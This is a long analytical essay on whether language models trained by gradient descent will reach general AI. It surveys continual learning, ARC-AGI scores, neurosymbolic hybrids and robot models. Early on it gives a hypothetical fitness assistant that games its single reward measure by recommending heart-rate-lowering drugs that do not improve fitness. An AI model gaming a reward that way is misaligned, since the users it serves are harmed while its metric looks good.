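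### Data from an agent's own actions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human text that can improve a strong model, and that no text contains discoveries nobody has made. They argue that experience doesn't run out in the same way, because a better agent gets further into a problem and so produces more useful data. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

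Silver and Sutton would let an agent learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting years, instead of from separate conversations. It would act through software and instruments as well as in words, and it would use a world model to plan. Its rewards would come from results. For example, someone who has eaten a cake would provide a better reward for the recipe than an expert who has only read it. An agent that depends on the expert's opinion can never get credit for an idea the expert fails to appreciate.

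This partly addresses the shortage of checkable tasks outside mathematics and code. But results can be slow to arrive, and a single measurement is easy to game. A fitness assistant rewarded only for a low resting heart rate might recommend drugs that lower it without improving fitness. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second network could choose which measurements count and adjust the choice when users are dissatisfied. Human judgement would still limit the reward, though people would be judging what happened to them rather than the assistant's proposals.

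AlphaProof is also a poor example for anyone who wants to replace language models, because DeepMind described it in 2024 as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The narrow thesis allows that combination. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the shift to experience may already have begun with language models, and developers have since gone much further in that direction. Of the changes Silver and Sutton propose, the continuous stream is the one today's models mostly lack.

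### Whether to start from text at all

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel proposed a compromise in which a model first imitates people, which gives it a reasonable starting point so that it gets some answers right, and then improves through experience. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a starting point has to be an initial guess about something true. He said a language model has no truth to guess at because it learns what a person would say rather than what will happen.

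That objection fits a pure text predictor better than a current model. Once developers reward a model for passing tests, it has a goal and a standard of success. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton replied that it is a special case, because the consequences of a mathematical step can be computed, while those of an action in the world have to be learned. But the Qwen Team's simulators did learn the consequences of actions, at least in software, from records of interactions. Sutton has a stronger point about what happens after training, because a model's weights stay the same even when a client reacts in a way it didn't predict.

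Sutton also used history to argue, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that methods which rely on computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. For instance, AlphaGo first learned from human games, and AlphaZero surpassed it without them. Sutton told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake but has always turned out to be one, perhaps because researchers get locked into it. But a program can learn Go by playing against itself, and the lesson is less certain to hold where practice is slow and a beginner almost never succeeds.

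Sutton handles distant rewards with temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The agent learns to predict its long-term success, and any rise in that prediction rewards the action that caused it. A founder who hopes to sell a company in ten years can therefore learn something from signing the first customer. This works well in backgammon and chess. But hardly any founder sees enough ten-year outcomes to learn the predictions from experience, so reading about thousands of other companies would be an obvious way to start.

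Silver now has the money to test the alternative. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. By September it had hired three people who worked with him on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the investors Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to science for itself: "No pre-training. No imitation." This is stricter than the proposal in the 2025 paper, which let agents use language models when they plan. If the superlearner became general AI, it would not support the narrow thesis, because no part of the system would have learned from text.

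Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is taking a different approach. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Oak Lab's two founders, presents their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it. Huang and Lin write that Silver's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If Sutton is right, that world will leave out much of what the agent needs, and Silver, his former co-author, will have repeated the mistake of trying to teach everything in advance.

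### Why a network forgets

Patel accepts much of what Sutton believes about learning on the job but doesn't think it rules out language models. He told Sutton that any system with human-level intelligence will need to be able to learn on the job, whether or not it starts from a language model. Developers can already update a model's weights at any time, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

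The program that learned the price of apples can show why. Suppose it also has to price pears, which cost £3 a kilogram, and has two parameters. It uses *s* for all fruit and adds *p* for pears:

price of apples = *s*

price of pears = *s* + *p*

After training on apples, *s* is 2 and *p* is 0. The ideal update would leave *s* alone and raise *p* to 1. But if the program then trains only on pears, the slope is the same for both parameters, because raising either one raises its price for pears by the same amount. Gradient descent therefore raises both equally, until *s* is 2.5 and *p* is 0.5. The program now prices pears correctly but overprices apples by 50p.

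Any two values that add up to 3 would have fitted the pears. Gradient descent found the nearest pair, and nothing in the loss penalised it for getting the apples wrong. Sutton made the same complaint more generally when he told Patel that if many solutions fit the data, gradient descent has no tendency to choose one that generalises well. A language model uses each of its weights for many skills, so training it on one law firm's contracts can make it worse at chemistry.

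Mixing in old examples solves the fruit shop problem, since only *s* = 2 and *p* = 1 fit both fruits. Developers do something similar when they train a model on new text. An agent at a law firm could rehearse a small sample of its old training data every night, but somebody would have to pay for this and decide which skills to protect.

Networks that learn for a long time can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, trained a network on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each to tell a new pair of image types apart. In one version, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. Networks kept learning when trained with the researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, which keeps ordinary gradient descent but regularly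 gives a few little-used neurons new random weights.

Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind that method, according to Sequoia Capital. The image experiment gives this claim limited support, because it measured how well the network learned each new task, not how well it remembered old ones.

### Notes in place of new weights

Today's agents avoid forgetting by leaving their weights unchanged and keeping notes in files. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explains that anything kept only in the model's input is lost when the conversation ends.

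Notes have advantages. A client's preference for invoices in euros fits in one line, and a manager can check it, correct it or delete it. The note applies only to that client and can't make the model worse at chemistry. Longer inputs also help, though less than they might seem to. K2-Horizon's models can take 512,000 tokens. At 250 words, or roughly 330 tokens, a minute, that is about 26 hours of reading, which a new employee absorbs in the first week.

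Patel's June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* compares giving a language model written notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play. No instructions would be good enough, because much of the skill can't be put into words. Patel had spent about 100 hours building language-model tools for his podcast and found that a model would pick up his taste during a session and lose it afterwards.

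The saxophone is an extreme case, since playing one is largely a motor skill. A lot of what an office worker learns can be written down, and good companies already try to record it. But experienced editors and negotiators also have trouble explaining what they do, and their skills are cognitive. Whether notes are enough for general AI depends on how much of this tacit skill a model already has from training and how much is particular to one workplace.

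### Trials of updating the weights

Experiments since 2025 suggest that developers can greatly reduce forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on older general knowledge. Its score on the older questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training, but by only 11 per cent when the researchers stored the facts in a large bank of memory slots and updated just the slots that those facts used much more than other text did. In the fruit shop, this would mean changing *p* and leaving *s* alone. The model learned the new facts about equally well with either method.

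In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model several skills in a row without making it worse at the earlier ones. A model usually does a task better with a demonstration in its input, so they used the model with the demonstration as a teacher and trained the same model to respond the same way without the demonstration. This stores what the model learned from the demonstration in its weights, which don't have to change much because the teacher's answers are close to what the model would have written anyway.

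A model can also keep learning while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a language model with 3 billion parameters that continues to train on its input by predicting each next token. The model used long inputs as well as an ordinary transformer, which can look back at every earlier token, and ran 2.7 times as fast on inputs of 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text. Weights apparently store the gist of a document well but exact details, such as a telephone number, poorly, so a practical system would probably keep notes as well.

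Cursor, the company that developed Composer 2, has used a form of continual learning in a product. In September 2025 it said that it retrains the model that suggests code as programmers type, using data on which suggestions they accept, and releases new versions throughout the day. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 per cent more often. But the model learns what programmers in general want, not how a particular company works.

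None of these trials followed a model through months in one job, which is what Patel has in mind. But each began with a model pretrained on text, which makes it likely that continual learning will be an addition to language models and not a reason to abandon them. If general AI turned out to need that addition, the narrow thesis as dated here would still be false, Sutton's rejection of text would also be wrong, and Patel would have the best claim to have been right.

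### Learning more from fewer examples

Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). His main criticism is that today's models generalise far worse than people, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarises it in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026).

He explained this to Patel in November 2025 by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best at it. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, which would explain why they do well on tests but make silly mistakes at work.

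Sutskever accepts that evolution has already done most of a person's training for sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than models need, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, not just better starting knowledge. This is a good argument, though general abilities that evolution did supply, such as planning and language, could account for some of the difference.

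The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the matter. A model that solves open problems is clearly generalising beyond its training examples, but it does so in the subject it has practised most, as the first student would. A more informative test would be to give a model and a person the same short introduction to an unfamiliar field and see who does better.

Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected 2026 to begin another age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He thought training at 100 times the scale would help but would not transform what models can do. Kaplan's account of 2026 partly supports him, because algorithms contributed more than computation. But those algorithms improved language models, and the results were more dramatic than Sutskever's remarks suggested.

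SSI keeps its research secret, and as of July 2026 it had released no notable model or paper. That month Nvidia agreed to invest in the company and increase its computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever told Bloomberg, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later Globes reported speculation that SSI had built a language model whose weights change as it reads, without the loss of knowledge or safety training that spoiled earlier attempts. The reports relied on unnamed experts and anonymous users, so they are weak evidence that SSI has solved the problem.

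Developers can add a memory to a finished model, but better generalisation would require a change in how the whole network learns. The resulting system could still learn mainly by predicting text, only from much less of it. In that case, Sutskever's criticism would have led to a better language model.

### One or two more breakthroughs

Hassabis is the mildest of these critics. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of general AI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer would also be needed. The gaps he has named include continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, as models that win medals in mathematics still fail at simple problems.

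Hassabis gives the narrow thesis a real chance of being true and treats most of the remaining possibilities as extensions of language models. His position seems sensible but is hard to test, because a "breakthrough" could be anything from a better memory to a world model trained on video. DeepMind could develop either, since it already works on both language models and Genie. Not all of Hassabis's colleagues agree with him about how much is missing. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some DeepMind researchers still believe language models can go a long way.

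### Byrnes and the edge of the broad thesis

Byrnes expects a much larger break from current methods. In the first part of *Foom & Doom*, published in June 2025, he argues that there is a fairly simple, far more powerful way of learning that nobody has found yet. He cites the human cortex as evidence. People invented language, science and technology without a library written by somebody else to learn from, and he doesn't think language models could do the same.

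Some object that if such an algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that this argument would have applied equally well to every method before researchers discovered it. Others expect language models to reach superintelligence before anything else is ready, but he doubts they can reach it at all. A third objection is that the new method would be just another kind of machine learning. He more or less agrees, but expects it to need so little computation, and to be so much harder to align, that the difference would matter enormously.

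The last objection is that language models will discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubted in 2025 that they could do that kind of conceptual work. His answer has since weakened, because language models have found proofs that specialists had sought for decades and now do a growing share of AI research. A new theory of learning is harder to check than a proof, but researchers can test a learning algorithm by running it.

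Byrnes's forecast falls outside the broad thesis unless the discovery he expects proves otherwise. The thesis requires gradient descent, while "another kind of machine learning" might or might not use it. If the missing algorithm turned out to be a new objective for a network trained by gradient descent, Byrnes would have predicted a success for the broad thesis. But he expects a learning algorithm that is still undiscovered, and neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in the way computers do. Even if such an algorithm reached general AI first, that would show only that gradient descent was slower, not that it was incapable of getting there.

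Sutton has moved closer to the limits of the broad thesis. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that today's technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. When he announced Oak Lab in July 2026, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. His published remedy, continual backpropagation, still trains a network by gradient descent, so it fits the broad thesis. Oak's target is a trillion-parameter mind that learns constantly on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, and reaching it may require a method outside that thesis.

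## Systems that combine neural networks with symbols or program search

A neurosymbolic system can fall outside the broad thesis even if its network learns by ordinary gradient descent, because hand-written rules may account for most of its abilities. But leading language models now routinely write and run programs, so a symbolic component alone doesn't show which thesis a system supports.

### Three questions to ask about a hybrid

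1. Did people design the symbolic part for this kind of task, or did the network write it?
2. Would removing the symbolic part destroy the ability, or only make the system slower and less reliable?
3. Does the range of problems the system can handle come from what the network learned, or from the search and its rules?

General AI must handle a wide range of tasks, so the most important question is which part of the system provides that range. If the neural network does, a general version of the system would support the broad thesis, and also the narrow thesis if the network is a language model. A general system that got its range from hand-written rules would support neither thesis.

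Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (January 2024) solves geometry problems from mathematical olympiads. An engine with hand-written rules first derives everything it can about the diagram, such as which angles are equal. If that doesn't prove the result, a transformer suggests an addition, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The system can't prove anything without the engine, which solved 14 of 30 test problems alone and 25 with the transformer's help. The transformer therefore supplies much of the invention, but the rules confine the system to geometry. The system also learned from about 100 million synthetic examples and no human writing, so its success is little evidence of what a model can learn from text. A general system descended from AlphaGeometry would fit only the broad thesis, and it wouldn't fit that either if people had to write a new engine for every subject.

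DeepMind's AlphaProof replaced the geometry rules with the formal language Lean, which can express nearly all of mathematics. Its pretrained language model proposes steps, and a tree search explores them. People designed the search, but it contains no knowledge of any branch of mathematics. The range of mathematics AlphaProof can handle therefore comes from what the network learned, so it fits the narrow thesis.

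An ordinary language model that checks its proofs in Lean is an easier case, and it also fits the narrow thesis, because the model writes the whole proof. Developers came close to running the removal test in July 2025, when language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in plain English and no proof checker. Lean was far more important for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it still only accepted or rejected steps that Claude and Alpöge had thought of.

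AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs. The models rewrite parts of a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. People wrote the evolutionary loop, and the models wrote the programs it tested. DeepMind got worse results without the loop, and without the language models, random edits would rarely produce a program that runs. The same models also worked on data-centre scheduling and chip design, so AlphaEvolve fits the narrow thesis as well, though it only works on problems for which someone can write an automatic evaluator.

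AlexNot, a system that searches for programs without a neural network, supports neither thesis. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes how it evolves programs that explain a few examples as compactly as possible, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. A separate version recovers differential equations from noisy measurements, so the approach isn't limited to puzzles. Because AlexNot relies on search and on knowledge supplied by people, any general AI developed from it would not be a result of gradient descent.

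### Chollet's case for searching through programs

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks it masters / (built-in knowledge + experience)

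A program that needs a million games to learn to play chess well is skilled at chess but, by this measure, not very intelligent. Chollet accordingly defines general AI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Like LeCun and his co-authors, who propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a target, Chollet values learning over what a system can already do.

Chollet thinks deep learning is good at perception and intuition but poor at finding exact rules from a few examples. A short program can express such a rule exactly, but finding that program is hard. Suppose a language has 100 operations and the right program takes ten steps. There are then 10²⁰ candidates, and a computer that tests a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 59,049 candidates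 would remain, and the same computer could test them in less than a tenth of a second. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started a company called Ndea in 2025 to develop this kind of guided search.

Ndea's approach could fit any of the three categories. If a language model guided the program search, the approach would support the narrow thesis. If the guide were instead a network that learned from puzzles or from its own attempts, the approach would support only the broad thesis, provided the network also learned most of the operations it combined. If people had to write a suitable programming language for each field, neither thesis would apply.

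### A puzzle with a different rule each time

Chollet published a test of this ability, now called ARC-AGI, along with his definition. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Knoop, runs the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new input. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

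In an invented example, the first pair shows a red square floating above a grey line in the input and resting on the line in the output. In the second, a blue bar and a green bar start at different heights and both end up on the line. In the third, a shape already touching the line stays where it is. Most people see at once that things fall until something stops them. The test input might then contain a yellow L, a shape that didn't appear in the examples. Guessing is hopeless, because even a 10 by 10 grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible colourings.

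A language model might describe the rule in words or write a Python function for it. A program search would combine operations such as "find the objects" and "move down" until a program reproduced all three outputs. A small recursive network produces a rough answer and revises it repeatedly, up to 16 times in the Tiny Recursive Model.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format, but its tasks usually combine two or more rules. For example, objects might fall and then take the colour of whatever they land on. At least two untrained members of the public solved each task. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to The Decoder, being faster than a person earns no bonus.

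### Scores up to late 2026

The first row of this table comes mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*, and several other rows from its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Some scores are for hidden test sets and others for public ones, so small differences between systems mean little.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning preserved |
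| Best entry on limited offline hardware, 2026 | – | 91.25% | 72.56% |
| Search over Python programs written by a language model, 2024–25 | 53.6% for $2,900 | 26.0% for $476 | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% for $252 | – |
| Vakde's transformer, trained from scratch | 44% for $0.67 | 7% | – |
| AlexNot, no neural network | – | 13.33% at $0.000035 a task | – |

The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 come from different software around the same model. ARC Prize's standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the standard setup, at 81.2 per cent.

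Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly between spring and September. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the spring, reports that neither model reached half of one per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, for about $19,000. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. More reasoning generally lowered the cost of the test, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

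Measured by the number of actions, a language model now learns these games as efficiently as people. But Chollet's measure also takes into account built-in knowledge and experience, and a language model has trained on trillions of tokens before its first game. Even when the test puzzles are private, developers can train a model on thousands of similar ones.

The small networks in the table use far less data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a transformer on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It needed no text, so its success supports only the broad thesis. ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for it, but this kind of system is improving too. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026, which is good for such a small network but well below what language models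 achieve.

### Program search moves into the language model

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 was mostly an engineering problem, but that efficiency would need "fundamental science and new ideas". The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a task. A commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31 per cent at 81 cents. Poetiq, an outside team, raised that model's score to 54 per cent by making it test and revise its answers repeatedly, but this increased the cost to $31 a task.

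Eleven months later, four contest teams passed 85 per cent. According to ARC Prize, such entries can spend up to $50 on computation for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Case and Danger put the median human attempt at 2.3 minutes, which would cost 77 cents at $20 an hour. Much of the gap in running costs has therefore closed. At least one strong entry needed no new kind of network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses an openly available language model and scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Separate agents write programs for a puzzle and test them, and another agent inspects and revises the results. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents record confirmed rules, failed guesses and useful scripts in files, and their weights don't change in response to the games.

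This is very close to what Chollet proposed, a network that guides a search through programs, but here the network is a language model and the programs are in Python instead of a language made for puzzles. By the three questions, it fits the narrow thesis. Chollet was right that searching and testing would help, but so far the gains have mostly supported the narrow thesis.

Chollet and colleagues go further and describe a chain of thought as a program in natural language. This seems partly right, since a reasoning model does try rules and reject those that fail. But if every chain of thought counts as program search, any success of a reasoning model will confirm Chollet's view, and the claim no longer distinguishes his approach from ordinary language models.

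Hand-built tools have helped less than one might expect. ARC Prize excludes software made specially for its games from the main leaderboard, because scores would then partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the software. That concern is reasonable, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one familiar game with such software, months before any model did well on unfamiliar ones. But when ARC Prize described the top three contest entries at the end of June, the winner, Tufa Labs, reported that hand-crafted tools had made its small language model worse, and that the model did better when it improvised its own code. The third-placed team had its best run with all the extra machinery it had built switched off.

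Combining learned and hand-written parts can still help when neither is very strong. Case and Danger added AlexNot to the winning neural system of 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. They want symbols to provide reasoning that people can read, at almost no cost, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

### Marcus and the symbols that Astra wrote

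Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbol manipulation. In one of his early examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, such as 0100 and 1010, which all end in 0. Asked to copy 0011, a simple network tends to answer 0010, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person infers the rule "the output is the input", which works for any number. Marcus calls this kind of rule an operation over variables and thinks a general system needs such operations as a basic part.

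Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes Marcus as expecting general AI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Marcus also argues that recent successes already do this, since AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine and chatbots now run Python.

Marcus's best evidence came from GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In one game it recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts, then planned its moves from that record. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models.

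The usual reply is that calling a tool doesn't change a model's architecture. A language model that uses Python has the same layout and training objective as before, much as a person with a calculator has the same brain. The reply is even stronger for Astra, because the symbols ARC Prize describes were text that the model wrote for its own use.

Marcus claims that general intelligence requires manipulating symbols, and that people have to build in the machinery for doing so. Astra's behaviour supports the first claim, as do the language models that could attach new names to the same family tree. But it is evidence against the second, because Astra apparently learned to make symbolic models through training. Marcus could answer that Python and Lean are built-in machinery, and that a network without them makes mistakes in long calculations. He would have a point about the systems people use,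 but the narrow thesis allows both tools, so it can be true even if he is right about them.

Marcus said the key question was how robust Astra's ability is, and he expected it to do best where answers can be verified. ARC-AGI can't settle that question because it lets a system check its attempts. Its puzzles come with examples to test a program against, and its games show the result of each move. Program search works so well on them for the same reason that AlphaEvolve works on matrices. Program search and Ndea's system would both have much less feedback to use if the task were to write a briefing paper.

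### LeCun's alternative to built-in symbols

LeCun accepts that people reason with symbols but denies that symbol manipulation has to be built into AI systems. In a 2022 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that the real dispute is over whether symbol manipulation must be present from the start or can be learned. Supporters of the narrow thesis agree with LeCun that it can be learned.

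His own account treats reasoning as energy minimization. The energy is a number that is low when a proposed answer fits all the requirements, and the system changes the answer to lower it. Suppose one person wants to meet at 10 o'clock and another at 14. The energy of a meeting at time *t* might be

(*t* − 10)² + (*t* − 14)²

The slope leads to the lowest point, 12 o'clock, from any starting time, without an explicit rule about compromise. But if the two also have to choose between a room in London and one in Leeds, there is no slope, because a meeting can't be half in each. For choices like that, LeCun's 2022 design can try every option or, when there are too many, use a method such as tree search. The design still fits the broad thesis.

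CompressARC, one of the prize-winning ARC systems that Chollet and colleagues describe, shows on a small scale that the idea can work. It has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes. It uses gradient descent to find the most compact description of the puzzle, without searching through separate candidates. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, which is remarkable for a network that had never seen another puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, where several rules usually combine, it solved only 4 per cent. Choosing which rules to combine is more like picking from separate options than adjusting a continuous quantity, so LeCun's exception for discrete search may have to cover a good deal of reasoning. Language models already search in discrete tokens, which he calls primitive, but no other approach has come close to their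 results on these puzzles.

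## Observations that would tell the two theses apart

A result favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view beforehand. Much of the evidence that people cite on both sides fails this test. For example, LeCun wouldn't be very surprised that language models lead on puzzles, because he expects them to do well with discrete symbols.

### How far a result should change someone's mind

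To update on a result, a person multiplies the probability they gave each view beforehand by the likelihood, which is the probability of the result if that view is true. They then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. As an illustration, someone might start by giving the narrow thesis 0.5, the broad-only position 0.4, and the view that no neural network will reach general AI 0.1.

The likelihood that a language model proves a famous conjecture might be 0.9 on the narrow thesis, 0.8 on the broad-only position and 0.5 if neural networks will fall short altogether. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.45, 0.32 and 0.05, which add up to 0.82. If one does prove such a conjecture, the probability of the narrow thesis therefore rises to 0.45/0.82, or about 0.55.

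Suppose that by the end of 2030 a robot built on a world model learns unseen chores in a few hours, while robots built on language models with equal computation fail. If the broad-only position is true, the probability of this result might be only 0.3, since critics of language models could be right without this breakthrough arriving by then. The probability would be much lower, say 0.05, if either of the other views is true.

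| | Before | Likelihood of the proof | After the proof | Likelihood of the robot | After the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow thesis | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Broad-only position | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| No neural network | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The proof is far more impressive than a robot that loads a dishwasher, but it is only weak evidence for the narrow thesis, because LeCun expects it too. More proofs wouldn't add much either. They come from the same ability, so after the first few, another is likely whichever view is right.

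If 2030 passes without such a robot, the probability of the narrow thesis rises only to 0.56, because the robot was unlikely by then on any view.

The result also depends on how closely someone thinks chores are related to cognitive work. General AI as defined here doesn't require physical skill, so language models could reach it and still control robots poorly. Someone who gives weight to that possibility might raise the robot's likelihood on the narrow thesis from 0.05 to 0.2, which would make the final probability of that thesis 0.44 instead of 0.17.

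### Robots built on language models and on video

A vision-language-action model starts as a language model that also handles images. Developers then train it on recordings of robots to output movements. Its main rival, the world-action model, usually starts as a video generator and learns to predict future frames together with the robot's actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) compares the two. The vision-language-action model is better at language and at recognizing what things are, but it learns about physics only from robot actions. The world-action model has learned how scenes change but is worse at following instructions.

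If the narrow thesis is true, robots built on language models should perform better and need less robot data as those models improve. LeCun would expect these robots to reach a limit that robots trained to predict the world can pass.

The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra, a general language model, with three strong vision-language-action models. These three come from *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), *VioLA* (2026) and *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports the results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

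| System | Language model inside | Robot training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Demonstrations and autonomous attempts on many robots, including failures, plus video of people | Folded T-shirts on a robot with no folding data about as well as expert operators on their first try |
| GR00T N1.7 with VioLA | Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | Mostly recordings of people | 31 of 35 object-handling trials on a humanoid |
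| ScaleVLA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 10 demonstrations per task | 87.8% on a set of simulated tasks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra itself | No separate robot training | 41.2% on 16 real two-armed tasks |

Yu and colleagues tested directly whether better language models make better robots. They froze models with 2 to 552 billion parameters and trained the same type of action network on top of each. The largest model did slightly better with 10 demonstrations per task than a 2-billion-parameter model with 50. The largest model plugged in a real charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 for the small one. When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings in simulation, the largest model succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time, and no smaller model exceeded 31.3 per cent.

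These results fit the narrow thesis, but the largest model also has a different design and developer. Size alone can't explain them, because one 32-billion-parameter model did worse on the changed scenes than a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) found no steady gain from larger language models on real robots, and only one of the three models it compared ever folded a shirt.

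*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports the best result for the other thesis. Its system, DreamZero, builds on a 14-billion-parameter video generator and was trained on about 500 hours of robot recordings. The researchers trained vision-language-action models on the same recordings, with the same batch size and number of steps, and tested all the systems on ten tasks missing from the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. On average, DreamZero got 39.5 per cent of the way through a task. The best vision-language-action model got 16.3 per cent of the way, even though it had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. The models without that extra training stayed below 1 per cent.

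After DreamZero was also trained on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the tasks, with no record of the robot actions needed, its average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. Learning by watching is the kind of learning LeCun has in mind, but the standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so chance could account for much of the gain.

*VioLA* got almost the opposite result on a humanoid, also with equal data and training budgets. Its two language-based systems completed 31 and 16 of 35 object-handling trials, while the world-action model completed 9. The gap between the two language-based systems was 15 trials, compared with 7 between the weaker one and the world-action model, so details of a system's design may matter more than its family. In standard simulated tests, *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) found similar scores for robots built on language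 models, video generators and image generators.

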